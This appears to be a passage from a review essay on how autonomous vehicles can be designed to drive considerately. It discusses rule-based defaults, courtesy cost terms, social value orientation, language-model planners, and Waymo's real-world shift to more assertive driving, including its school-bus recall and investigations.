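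A default applies unless the AV has a good enough reason to depart from it. *Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties* (2019) proposes a logic for self-driving cars based partly on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that a duty such as keeping a promise is binding unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. This approach fits the Highway Code's advisory rules fairly well, because a court can take a breach into account without treating it as an offence. It is difficult to specify what counts as a good enough reason. A default hardly constrains the AV if saving a few seconds is enough to override it, but it becomes a strict rule if no reason is enough.

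Ross also thought that an overridden duty still has some force, and that someone who justifiably breaks a promise should try to make up for it. Once an ordinary software exception applies, the rule no longer affects what the car does. In a rulebook, an overridden rule can still affect the car's behaviour through the violation score. An AV that has good reason to enter the narrow street ahead of the van should still minimise the violation by getting out of the way as quickly as it safely can.

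Advisory rules probably work best as defaults with violation scores, ranked by their purpose instead of their wording. Leaving a gap for a cyclist would rank near the top with the other safety rules, and returning promptly to the left lane would rank lower, closer to progress. Designers would have to judge each rule's purpose separately, and could get some wrong.

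## Building consideration into the planner's costs or learning it from drivers

A designer can make an AV considerate without writing a separate directive for every narrow street and merge. The designer can add other people's inconvenience to the costs the planner weighs and let the planner work out when to give way, train the software on human driving, or give a language model a general norm to apply. Somebody still has to make the moral choices, and with these methods they may be harder for outsiders to find.

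### The courtesy cost

Some planners predict how people will react to the AV. Sun and colleagues pointed out that such planners can become aggressive, because a planner that expects another driver to brake has little reason not to cut in. They therefore added a courtesy term to the AV's cost:

*J* = *S* + *λ* · max(0, *H* − *B*)

Here *S* is the AV's own cost, which covers safety, speed, comfort and progress. *H* is the other driver's cost if the AV carries out its plan. *B* is a baseline, the lowest cost that driver could have had in some alternative situation. The weight *λ* sets how much the difference between *H* and *B* matters. Subtracting *B* leaves out costs the AV didn't cause, such as a queue further ahead. The AV also gets no credit for leaving the driver better off than the baseline, since people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

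Sun and colleagues tried three baselines. Suppose an AV and a van approach a row of parked cars from opposite ends, and time is the only cost. Going first saves the AV 4 seconds and delays the van's driver by 2.

| Baseline | Van's delay in the baseline | Courtesy cost of going first | What the AV does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AV isn't on the road | 0 s | 2 s | Waits if *λ* is above 2 |
| The AV is there only to help the van's driver | 0 s | 2 s | Waits if *λ* is above 2 |
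| The AV carries on as before and gets there first | 2 s | 0 s | Goes first, whatever *λ* is |

The choice of baseline can therefore decide who goes first. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues, a human driver wanted to turn right as the AV approached from the left, going straight. The AV went first when the baseline was the AV keeping its speed, but slowed to let the driver turn under either of the other baselines.

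Each choice of baseline implies a view of what drivers owe each other. If the baseline is the AV's own earlier behaviour, the AV can approach fast enough to arrive first and then owe the van nothing. If the baseline is an empty road, the van's delay counts against the AV even when the parked cars are on the van's side and the AV has priority. If the baseline is an AV that exists only to help, the AV may have to do extreme favours. In one simulation, an AV with a high *λ* reversed to block the car behind it until an oncoming driver had passed. Sun and colleagues accept that this may not be practical on real roads. A designer could also base the comparison on the law, using the time the van would wait if both drivers followed Rule 163, but that puts a directive back inside the cost.

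Later researchers chose other baselines. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) compares how the other driver would probably behave with and without the AV, and penalises any difference, whether or not it leaves the driver worse off. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) assumes that a driver following the AV wants to travel at the speed limit, and measures courtesy by how far the driver's speed departs from it. An AV that slows down for fog or a school therefore counts as discourteous to the driver behind.

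Sun and colleagues also tested whether people drive as if their costs included a courtesy term. They applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the costs that would explain observed behaviour, to 100 recorded lane changes from a Californian motorway. When they compared the resulting trajectories with 53 other lane changes, adding courtesy brought the trajectories closer to what people had done. This is fair evidence that drivers allow for the person behind them, at least in one manoeuvre on one road. The simulated driving is weaker evidence for using the method in traffic, because the planner looked only one second ahead, was given the other driver's costs and accounted for courtesy to just one person.

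### Social value orientation

Psychologists use social value orientation (SVO) to describe how someone divides rewards between themselves and another person. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied it to driving. They express it as an angle *φ* and combine the driver's own reward *r*₁ with the other driver's reward *r*₂:

*U* = *r*₁ cos *φ* + *r*₂ sin *φ*

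A driver at 0° is egoistic and counts only their own reward. A driver at 45° is prosocial and counts their own and the other person's reward equally, while a driver at 90° is altruistic and counts only the other person's. A driver at −45° is competitive and gains from making the other person worse off.

For the AV and the van, the benefit of going first rather than waiting is 4 cos *φ* − 2 sin *φ*. This is zero when tan *φ* = 2, so the AV yields once its angle exceeds about 63°. If two cars behind the van would also lose 2 seconds each, and the AV adds their delays to the van's, the threshold falls to about 34°.

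An AV set to the prosocial 45° would therefore go ahead of the van, because that saves 2 seconds overall. The formula doesn't include whose turn it is. If the parked cars are on the AV's side, it should give way under the Code, though many people would call going first sensible. In this example, tan *φ* plays the same role as *λ* in the courtesy cost, but SVO has no baseline for separating a delay the AV imposes from one the other driver ought to accept.

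Schwarting and colleagues mainly used SVO to predict what other drivers would do. They tested it on 92 recorded merges on a motorway in Los Angeles. Compared with a method that treated other cars as moving obstacles, modelling the drivers as egoists who respond to each other cut the prediction error by 5%, giving each driver the best fixed SVO angle cut it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge cut it by 25%. These results show that the angle helps to predict merging, but they don't show whether an AV using it drives more considerately.

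In a simulated left turn, the AV let two egoistic drivers pass and turned in front of an altruistic one who slowed down. That keeps traffic moving, but a fleet that did it everywhere would make considerate drivers do most of the waiting. *Learn2Drive* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing how attackers can in turn exploit a prosocial AV. It also applies the SVO formula to a car that follows other traffic. In simulation, changing the car's aim from saving its own energy to smoothing the flow raised the average speed of the vehicles behind it by at least 38%.

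### Urgency or character?

A driver's angle comes from observed movements, but *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) objects that it is unfair to judge people's ethics from driving data alone, because driving also reflects how urgent the trip is. The data may make someone taking a sick child to hospital look egoistic and someone in no hurry look altruistic.

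The recordings used by Schwarting and colleagues fit this objection quite well. Merging drivers came out as more competitive than the others, perhaps because they had to find a gap. In one merge, a driver appeared egoistic, then prosocial for long enough to let the other car in, then egoistic again, all within seconds. The driver's character presumably didn't change twice in that time. *SocialTraj* (2025), a later prediction method, assumes that the angle stays the same during a short interaction, which is simpler but would miss such a change.

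The objection matters little if the AV only needs to predict whether the van will stop. It matters much more if the designer treats observed angles as evidence of how considerate people think drivers should be. An AV trained on recordings from the morning rush would then learn to be only as considerate as people are when they are late for work.

Wang and colleagues suggest counting how often a driver violates other people's right of way instead. Drivers in a hurry would still score badly, but for their conduct rather than their motives. Counting violations requires a definition of right of way, so the designer again needs a written rule. In simulation, a planner that included this measure increased the smallest time gaps to other vehicles by about 42% and average speed by 2.5%. The planner had several other new components, so the measure may account for only part of the improvement.

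Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SocialDriveGen*, make two further criticisms of the single angle. It can't distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one who cares little about anybody's safety, including their own. It also assumes that drivers know each other's goals. An AV can tell that hard braking is unpleasant for the van's driver, but not that the driver has a train to catch. Tian and colleagues therefore apply the angle only to safety, comfort and orderly driving, and add a second number for how much these matter compared with completing the manoeuvre. They use the result to generate varied traffic for testing AVs.

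### Learning norms from people

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, looked for norms in a simple game. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. Their straight paths crossed, and they could change only their speed. Each player started with 50 points and lost some for time spent speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crossed first gained 50 points. If they collided, the vehicle's player scored −100 and the pedestrian's −150.

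The researchers recorded 3,456 interactions between 96 people and compared those with high and low combined scores. Three things distinguished the good ones:

- **The outcome became predictable early.** The researchers estimated the probabilities *p* of the pedestrian going first, the vehicle going first and a collision, and calculated the entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. Three equally likely outcomes give about 1.58, while probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give about 0.57.
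- **The players had complementary aims.** Their SVO angles added up to about 90°, so one pressed on while the other yielded. The sum was lower if both raced and higher if both held back.
- **The player with the advantage usually went first**, for example because they started closer or faster.

The second finding shows that a considerate AV should not always have the highest possible angle, because two altruists would both wait.

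Yang and colleagues then wrote the three principles into prompts for five small language models. In a test against recorded human movements, the models generally coordinated poorly without the principles and better with them. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small neural networks to copy the decisions that one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made under four prompts. Another 24 people each played 72 rounds against these networks. The table compares the network with the three principles to each alternative.

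| Compared with | Combined score of both players | AI's own score |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that only described the task | Nearly 4 times as high | About 2.5 times as high |
| A prompt to infer the other player's intention first | 51% higher | 9% higher |
| A prompt to put avoiding collisions first | 12% higher | 11% higher |
| Two people playing each other | 43% higher | 24% higher |

The people who played against this network also scored more than those who played against the others, so the AI did not succeed at their expense. But the instruction to avoid collisions, on its own, produced most of the improvement over the basic prompt. A perfectly smooth crossing earned the pair 150 points and a collision lost them 250, so the combined score depends heavily on how often they crashed and is a less sensitive measure of consideration.

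Networks trained to imitate the recorded players did worse than the network with the principles when the programs played each other. The network trained only on the best human interactions did worse than those trained on a wider mixture, probably because its training data included no examples of people recovering from a bad start. A developer who collects only examples of considerate driving could have the same problem.

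### Language models that drive

Researchers have also put language models into the planner itself, rather than using them to translate legal text into logic beforehand. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) built a language-model planner that produces a plan about 20 times a second, or about 10 times a second if it first writes a short explanation. They combined it with a rule-based planner, which scores the language model's proposal alongside its own. On two sets of difficult scenarios, simulated with traffic that reacts to the AV, the language model set a new record for learned planners and the rule-based planner set one for rule-based planners.

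Ghosh and colleagues found that many supposedly hard scenarios needed only a lane change, which rules handle well. They wanted to use the language model for ambiguous cases, such as a crowded junction where nobody clearly has priority. However, the rule-based score covers collisions, staying on the road, speed, direction, progress and comfort, with no term for delaying other people. If the language model proposed waiting for the van, the proposal could get a lower score for lost progress.

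In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) tried to make a language model's words match its driving. Their model chooses to stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate, and adds a target such as a final speed. A second component turns this decision into a trajectory. The system completed about 56% of 220 short simulated routes in time. This was competitive with the best systems on that test but far from what driving on public roads requires.

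A written norm can enter a learned system in several ways.

| Way in | How it works | Possible use in the narrow street |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model receives the norm as an instruction while driving | Tell it to leave room for oncoming traffic |
| Reward | Training favours behaviour that satisfies the norm | Deduct points whenever the van has to brake |
| Label | The model learns from examples marked with the right decision | Mark recorded encounters "wait" or "go" |
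| Filter | Separate software removes forbidden decisions | Block entry if the time margin is too short |

Yang and colleagues used their principles as prompts and, in a separate test, as rewards. Zhang and colleagues used labels and a filter, and put facts about the scene into the prompt. They took each label from what an expert driver did over the next 3 seconds, so it records the driver's decision but not whether that decision was considerate. Their filter forbids keeping speed or accelerating when the stop line of a red light is within reach.

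A prompt is the easiest to change, but the model may follow it too weakly or too strongly. The instruction to avoid collisions made the models in the game much too hesitant in the test against recorded movements. A filter gives the firmest control over a decision, but it needs a formal rule with numbers, such as the one for the narrow street. The trajectory might still not follow the permitted decision, because Zhang and colleagues train the planner to follow it but do not enforce this.

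### Whose values, and whose habits?

The public can at least read in a directive what the AV is supposed to do and object to it, but a courtesy weight means little to anyone who doesn't know its baseline and units. Sun and colleagues suggest learning the weight from human drivers, or setting it higher when the AV has no passengers. Schwarting and colleagues would let the user choose the AV's angle or let it change with the situation, so that the AV could become more competitive during a merge, for instance. A user setting looks similar to the "ethical knob" that Reed and colleagues rejected.

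*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* took courtesy levels from a survey of 182 people. The survey asked whether an AV would sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians and whether it should, and the distributions of answers differed. This difference is a good reason to ask people what an AV should do rather than what they expect it to do. But someone's answer about sacrificing a passenger may be a very poor guide to how long they think an AV should wait behind parked cars.

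If an AV learns consideration from drivers, the drivers in its training data determine how considerately it drives, and it can also pick up their bad habits. Sun and colleagues warned that inverse reinforcement learning produces a model of human drivers, which might not be what an AV should aim for. For example, an AV trained on the traffic recordings that Esterle and colleagues checked might learn to cut in too close to the car behind.

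In a more troubling example from the pedestrian game, the vehicle tended to go first even from equal starting positions, presumably because its player had less to lose in a crash. Yang and colleagues included this in their principle about advantage, so their prompt encourages the vehicle to be somewhat more assertive and the pedestrian more cautious. This helped the players coordinate, but on a real street it would mean that people on foot give way because a car can hurt them. At a zebra crossing, the Highway Code requires drivers to give way to pedestrians. Directives can include bad habits too, but because someone has to write them down, others can object to them.

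### Breaches and unfamiliar situations

An investigator can check an AV's log against a formal rule to see whether the AV broke it, but a courtesy cost only measures how inconsiderate the AV was. The log might show that the AV delayed another driver by 2 seconds because its planner calculated that the benefit outweighed the delay. This is a breach only if somebody has set a limit on delay, and such a limit is a formal rule. The investigator would also have to reconstruct what the other driver would have done in the baseline case used to measure the delay. A system that has only learned to imitate human drivers has no stated norm that it could breach.

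Language models can explain their driving decisions, but this may not solve the problem because the explanations may not match the driving. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier system, MindDrive, stated decisions that contradicted its own planned trajectory in the vast majority of video frames. Their system reduced the mismatch to 1.8%, which makes the stated decision much more useful as a record. But the check covers only whether the AV did what it said, such as slowing down. It can't show that the stated reason was the real one, or that slowing down was considerate.

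The case for learned approaches is stronger in unfamiliar situations. Whoever wrote a directive about oncoming traffic may never have thought of a rider leading a second horse. A courtesy cost can always be computed, but it reflects only the quantities it includes, and seconds of delay don't measure how frightened a horse is. A language model has probably learned from its training text that horses bolt, and could slow the car without a rule for horses.

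It is much harder to establish that a planner using a language model will handle a situation nobody thought of. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, found that researchers usually manage physical hazards with formal guarantees, but rely heavily on tests for unfamiliar situations and for problems in interpreting a scene. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, reviewed work up to May 2026 and found that the evidence for planning with language models still came mainly from simulation. A developer can add the horses to a simulation, but that doesn't test how the planner handles a situation the developer didn't foresee.

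## What concrete driving rules have done on real roads

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In 2025 it published a definition of good driving, and that year people in San Francisco noticed that its cars had become less polite. Waymo is the clearest example of what happens when engineers choose a working version of considerate driving and then change it, though much of the evidence comes from news reports and from Waymo itself.

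### Good driving as what people ought to expect

In *Being good (at driving)*, Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) call good driving "drivership". Most of the main authors work at Waymo, which presents the idea to the public in *Introducing Drivership*. The researchers reviewed earlier definitions and found a long list of qualities, such as being courteous, assertive, smooth and defensive, with no agreement on which matter most. So they started from what road users expect of each other and separated three kinds of expectation. The last column of the table applies these to the narrow street.

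| Expectation | Meaning | After a minor motorway collision | Parked cars on the van's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | What people think others will do | The other driver leaves the scene | The van may come through first anyway |
| Normative | What people think others ought to do | Both drivers pull onto the hard shoulder | The van waits |
| Furtherance | What people could do to make road travel better | Both drivers take the next exit and stop there | Both drivers slow early and make their intentions clear |

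Drivership means driving as most of a society thinks drivers should, as far as physics and technology allow. This is a better target than average behaviour, because a car that copied what drivers usually do would speed. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues reject widespread rule-breaking as a benchmark.

The framework covers "safety-centric" behaviour, which directly affects the chance of injury, and "socially aware" behaviour, such as not cutting people off. Drivership requires safety but not always courtesy, so an AV that always went ahead of the van with a safe margin might qualify. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues want developers to keep studying bad manners that put nobody at risk, but they don't treat them as evidence that a car is unsafe, so discourtesy would rarely stop a company from putting a car on the road.

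It's also unclear who decides what society expects. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues suggest drawing on sources such as traffic rules, training materials and interviews, and accept that no single source is enough. They note that the same lane change may seem aggressive to drivers in one region and normal to drivers elsewhere. In practice, the developer has to choose between these views.

### From polite to "confidently assertive"

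At an American four-way stop, drivers all have to stop and then take turns. When two arrive together, the driver on the right is supposed to go first, but often the more assertive one does. Early Waymos always let the other driver go, according to the journalist Katherine Bindley in WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, an NPR interview.

This changed during 2025. SFist reported that the cars had begun to roll forward at crossings when a pedestrian had nearly reached the other side. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, described two Waymos zigzagging between lanes in a tunnel. Another set off from a four-way stop with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo after it made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it.

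Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that Waymo couldn't have expanded in San Francisco without the change. For example, when a delivery truck blocks the lane on a road with a double yellow line, drivers shouldn't cross the line, but they shouldn't obstruct traffic either. Waymos now go round the truck, as most people would. In rulebook terms, Waymo has ranked progress above the lane marking, at least in this situation.

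According to SFist, David Margines, another product director, gave the San Francisco Chronicle a different reason: an assertive driver is more predictable because "you do things that you expect other humans on the road to do". This reason relies on empirical expectations, about what drivers do, whereas Waymo's framework relies on normative ones, about what drivers should do. Going round the truck probably meets both, but rolling towards a pedestrian who is still on the crossing meets only the empirical ones.

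The people Bindley interviewed disagreed, roughly according to whether they were riding in a Waymo, walking near one or driving behind one. A regular passenger who had once sat for minutes behind a double-parked car now found Waymos as good as Uber drivers. A pedestrian was startled when one accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it, and preferred the way they used to drive. A local driver didn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo making a full stop on an empty street, but didn't entirely trust it to judge when a rolling stop was safe. Waymo said its cars are designed to stop fully. These are individual reports and can't show how common each behaviour is.

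The San Bruno officers couldn't issue a ticket because California law didn't let police cite a car without a driver. From July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 lets police issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. An officer can check a forbidden U-turn against a sign, but it would be much harder to write a notice for startling a pedestrian, so the procedure gives companies more reason to obey the exact rules than to drive considerately.

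### School buses and a rule that left little to judge

Waymo has also had trouble with a rule that needs almost no interpretation. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. In temporal logic this is "stopped U signals off", where U means "until". NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that Waymos that had stopped or were stopping would set off again while the signals were still on. The report's defect description also mentions features meant to keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles, so a directive about making way for others may have been involved.

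The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo in Georgia drove around a bus while children were getting off. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. By late January, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 violations, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the violations had continued after the recall.

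At least one later case had a human cause. On 12 January, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports these preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB also found that five other vehicles had passed the same bus. The Waymo had apparently applied a correct rule to false information.

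There is still no final outcome. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that NHTSA has replaced its first investigation with a new one. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported in November that the regulator is now examining whether the fix worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it. The new investigation covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026.

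Austin's schools had suggested a simpler solution, asking Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that Waymo refused. No planner could have made that decision, because some of the choices that make a fleet considerate are made by the company and not by the car's software.

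### When giving way stops being considerate

Waymo's explanation for the change in style is partly commercial, but giving way is not always considerate. A car that gives way to everyone delays the people behind it, as happened with the queue behind the parked cars. One of the experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* wanted AVs to avoid being so cautious that they disrupt traffic.

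Deferring to other road users can also confuse them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes three events, some real and some simulated, in which a pedestrian or cyclist ran into a Waymo at low speed. In all three, the car had just slowed and stopped in a way the other person may not have expected. This is a very small sample, but it is consistent with the simulator studies of bottlenecks, where people did best when the AV made its intention clear early.

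A third problem can develop over time. If people learn that a car will always stop, they have no reason to let it go first. Roboticists call the result the "freezing robot problem". *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) analyses it as a version of chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Here the players are an AV and either another vehicle at an unmarked junction or a pedestrian crossing the road. The paper proves that if the players can signal only through their positions, the best strategy for both includes some chance of letting a collision happen.

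A single-turn version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that giving way costs 2 seconds, and that each player considers a crash as bad as losing 100 seconds. Let *q* be the probability that the AV goes. A pedestrian who also goes loses 100*q* seconds on average, and one who waits loses 2. The pedestrian therefore has a reason to wait only if:

100*q* ≥ 2, or *q* ≥ 0.02

If both players go 2% of the time, they collide in one in 2,500 encounters (0.02²). If they consider a crash as bad as losing a million seconds, they collide in only four in a trillion. But if *q* is exactly zero, the pedestrian goes every time and the AV always loses 2 seconds, so it never moves on a street where somebody steps out every 2 seconds.

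In the full game, the players approach the crossing point over a series of turns. On each turn, both simultaneously choose whether to advance one square or two. They become more likely to yield as they get closer, and once only one of them yields, the other goes first.

The result depends on several assumptions that don't hold on most streets. The players can't stop completely, steer round each other or signal, and neither has legal priority. They want only to save time and avoid a crash, so neither gives way out of kindness. Real drivers do, and an AV can also move sideways or use a display. The model therefore shows that an AV that always yields needs something else to limit how often others take advantage, such as traffic lights, manners or the law, but not that the AV has to threaten people. Fox and colleagues suggest adding other signals to make collisions less likely.

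*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test with a real AV. Each of 27 people crossed the path of a small self-driving vehicle 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and a passenger could stop it at once. The pedestrians had to take small steps so that they moved slowly too. When the two were on course to meet, the pedestrian won 57% of the time. People became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicts.

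The best fit, however, implied that people considered a "crash" only as bad as losing 3 seconds. Soni and Fox would have expected a figure in the millions for a real collision. They suggest that the pedestrians were partly avoiding the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close, and that this discomfort could deter people without a real risk of collision. That would be safer, but an AV that deliberately made pedestrians uncomfortable would be hard to call considerate.

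Soni and Fox didn't include a vehicle that always yields, so their experiment can't show whether one would freeze. One small hint is that the pedestrians involved in the passenger's three emergency stops all said they had been testing the passenger's reactions and would have been less aggressive if nobody had been there to stop the vehicle.

### Who gets priority when companies write the rules

In *Code, Culture, and Concrete*, Tennant, Neels and colleagues (2021) worry about what coding does to road rules in general. They describe four layers of rules: what physics allows, what the law requires, what official advice recommends and what people usually do. Drivers move between these without much thought, as when British drivers ignore the Highway Code and flash their headlights to let someone through. The researchers expect software to remove the distinctions between the layers, turn flexible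 rules into strict ones and apply the same version everywhere.

They fear that this could also settle who has priority, as happened with early cars. In the 1920s, American pedestrians began giving way to cars because they had little choice, and motorists then used this as evidence that pedestrians didn't belong in the street. Supporters of AVs have already argued that pedestrians should behave more predictably, or even carry electronic tags that sensors can detect. An engineer at one AV company told the researchers that "these systems educate people", and asked why the law shouldn't change to match the company's rules.

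One reply is that today's soft rules are already unfair. Tennant and colleagues cite studies in which drivers yielded less often to pedestrians from some racial groups, and in which drivers of expensive cars were less likely to give way in some places. A hard rule to yield at every crossing would treat everyone alike, as long as the sensors detected everyone equally well. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Adam Millard-Ball goes further and argues that pedestrians would have the advantage in a city of AVs. They could step out whenever a car had room to brake, knowing that no drunk or distracted driver was at the wheel. Cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane for the same reason. Tennant and colleagues also accept that coding the rules could correct some of the unfairness of car-dependent cities if governments manage it well.

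Events in San Francisco partly undermine both positions. Waymo's early deference gave other people an advantage, but the company later took some of it away with software updates. Because Waymo could change the rules, they were less rigid than Tennant and colleagues feared, and pedestrians' advantage was less secure than Millard-Ball expected. The greater concern is probably that a company can change who goes first across a whole city without consulting pedestrians.

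### London's narrow streets

Waymo's London rollout will test whether one driving style can work in very different places. Eastern Eye's *Waymo fleet trains on London's unique streets ahead of driverless taxi rollout* reports that staff first drove the cars around the city manually so that the system could learn local features such as zebra crossings, where drivers and pedestrians often rely on eye contact. When autonomous tests began in April 2026, a Waymo co-founder said the company's driving AI was "generalizing very well", according to Semafor's *Waymo pilots autonomous cars in London*.

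A month later, residents of a narrow, cobbled dead-end street complained that a Waymo had turned into it at 4.15 in the morning. One of them filmed the car mounting the kerb as it tried to reverse out. It happened twice more by the middle of the week, according to LBC's *Waymo self-driving car wakes London street at 4am after taking dead* (2026). The test cars carried safety drivers, so the software may not have controlled every movement. But no rule about gaps or priority would prevent this kind of inconsiderate driving. Even a car that reversed perfectly could have woken the residents, because the mistake was repeatedly choosing a route into the dead end.

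Uber and the British company Wayve began a robotaxi service in London in September 2026, with a person at the wheel. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars' private hire licences require a human driver, and that nobody had yet used the legal route to driverless taxis, which opened in May. London therefore had no record by then of how a driverless car deals with an oncoming van.

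### What crash statistics leave out

In December 2025, Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers have, and its cars had driven 100 million driverless miles by then. That month it also told The Robot Report that it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. By May 2026 it claimed five times fewer injury crashes of all kinds, or about 80% fewer, according to LBC. An earlier study by Waymo's researchers used data from 56.7 million miles, according to The Autopian's *Waymo Report Suggests Automated Vehicles Are Better At Avoiding Crashes Than Humans*.

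These figures compare Waymo with human drivers in general. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* considers this a weaker test than a comparison with careful drivers. The figures are also a poor measure of consideration, because polite and assertive Waymos could have the same crash rate even though people on the street would notice the difference. A car that passes a school bus, cuts in or hurries a pedestrian affects the figures only if somebody gets hurt. The January incident in Austin involved no crash. If an AV pushes through and an oncoming driver brakes hard to avoid it, that driver helps keep the AV's record clean.

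Measuring consideration would mean recording smaller events, such as how often other drivers brake sharply because of the AV, how long they wait for it and how often pedestrians step back. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe one such measure, which scores how far a car's movements differ from what other people would have predicted. It would detect the sudden stops that confused cyclists. But people soon come to expect a car that pushes in at every junction to do so, so it could score well despite being inconsiderate.

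### A model of a careful driver

In June 2026 Waymo introduced a benchmark called Reference Driver (ReD), which simulates how a careful and competent person would respond to a conflict in traffic. Developers can put ReD and the AV in the same simulated situation and compare the results. UN Regulation 157 already includes models of this kind, but when researchers tested two of them against recorded driving, one generally reacted later than real drivers and the other earlier.

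Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, set out the research behind ReD. The model applies active inference, the theory mentioned earlier, and the simulated driver works as follows:

1. It judges another vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast it is growing, so it is less certain about distant vehicles.
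2. It imagines many possible movements for that vehicle and favours those that follow traffic norms. If the vehicle starts to break a norm, the model stops assuming that it will behave.
3. It adds up its "surprise" as events turn out worse than it prefers. When the total reaches a threshold, it makes a new plan, which reproduces the delay in human reactions.
4. It picks the plan that best balances speed, staying in lane, gentle control, safe margins, avoiding or softening a collision, and learning more about the situation.

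Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two kinds of conflict, a car ahead braking suddenly and an oncoming car cutting across. They then tested it with the same settings on a third kind, a car failing to give way at a junction. The model closely reproduced how people had behaved in earlier studies, including when they responded and whether they braked or swerved.

This makes ReD a good test of emergency responses, but the list in step 4 doesn't include other people's delay or comfort. Schumann and colleagues also specified the relevant norms separately for each conflict. They assumed that the other vehicle wouldn't react to the simulated driver, although consideration is mostly about how two road users adjust to each other. Waymo says that ReD can also model drivers who anticipate a risk before it becomes a conflict, and that researchers could extend it to other interactions.

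On 23 January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran into the road near her school from between queuing cars, and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. The company said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to an earlier Waymo model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy depends on the square of the speed, so by these figures the Waymo hit her with less than a fifth of the energy that the human driver would have.

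But the model compares only the response, starting from the same 17 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, which includes how fast it was going beforehand. A rough calculation suggests how much that could matter. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that loses 11 mph from 17 would stop completely from a little under 16:

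√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

A considerate driver who saw the queue of parents and slowed by 2 mph might therefore not have hit her, even without unusual luck or better reactions than the Waymo's.

### Testing for common sense

In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, De Freitas and colleagues (2021) proposed tests that cover more of everyday driving than "driverless dilemmas", which are puzzles about whom a car should hit when it can't avoid hitting somebody. Their criteria are that an AV should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable (SPRUCE). Fraade-Blanar and colleagues consider these criteria among the clearest definitions of good driving.

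The criteria support going round the delivery truck, because that is reasonable and easy to explain, and other drivers expect it. The rolling start at a crossing does worse because it may be predictable but isn't comfortable for the pedestrian. The criteria conflict at a four-way stop, where always letting the other driver go is uniform but isn't reasonable when cars are queuing behind.

British law also uses the word "reasonable" to define consideration, so whoever applies the criteria still has to decide what is reasonable. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues make a similar objection to all such lists, since people disagree about which qualities matter and the answer changes with the situation. The criteria would be more useful as questions for people than as targets for software. A regulator could film a fleet at the same junctions before and after an update, then ask drivers, cyclists and pedestrians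 to rate the clips without knowing which were filmed before it. Waymo's change of driving style would have been well suited to this test.
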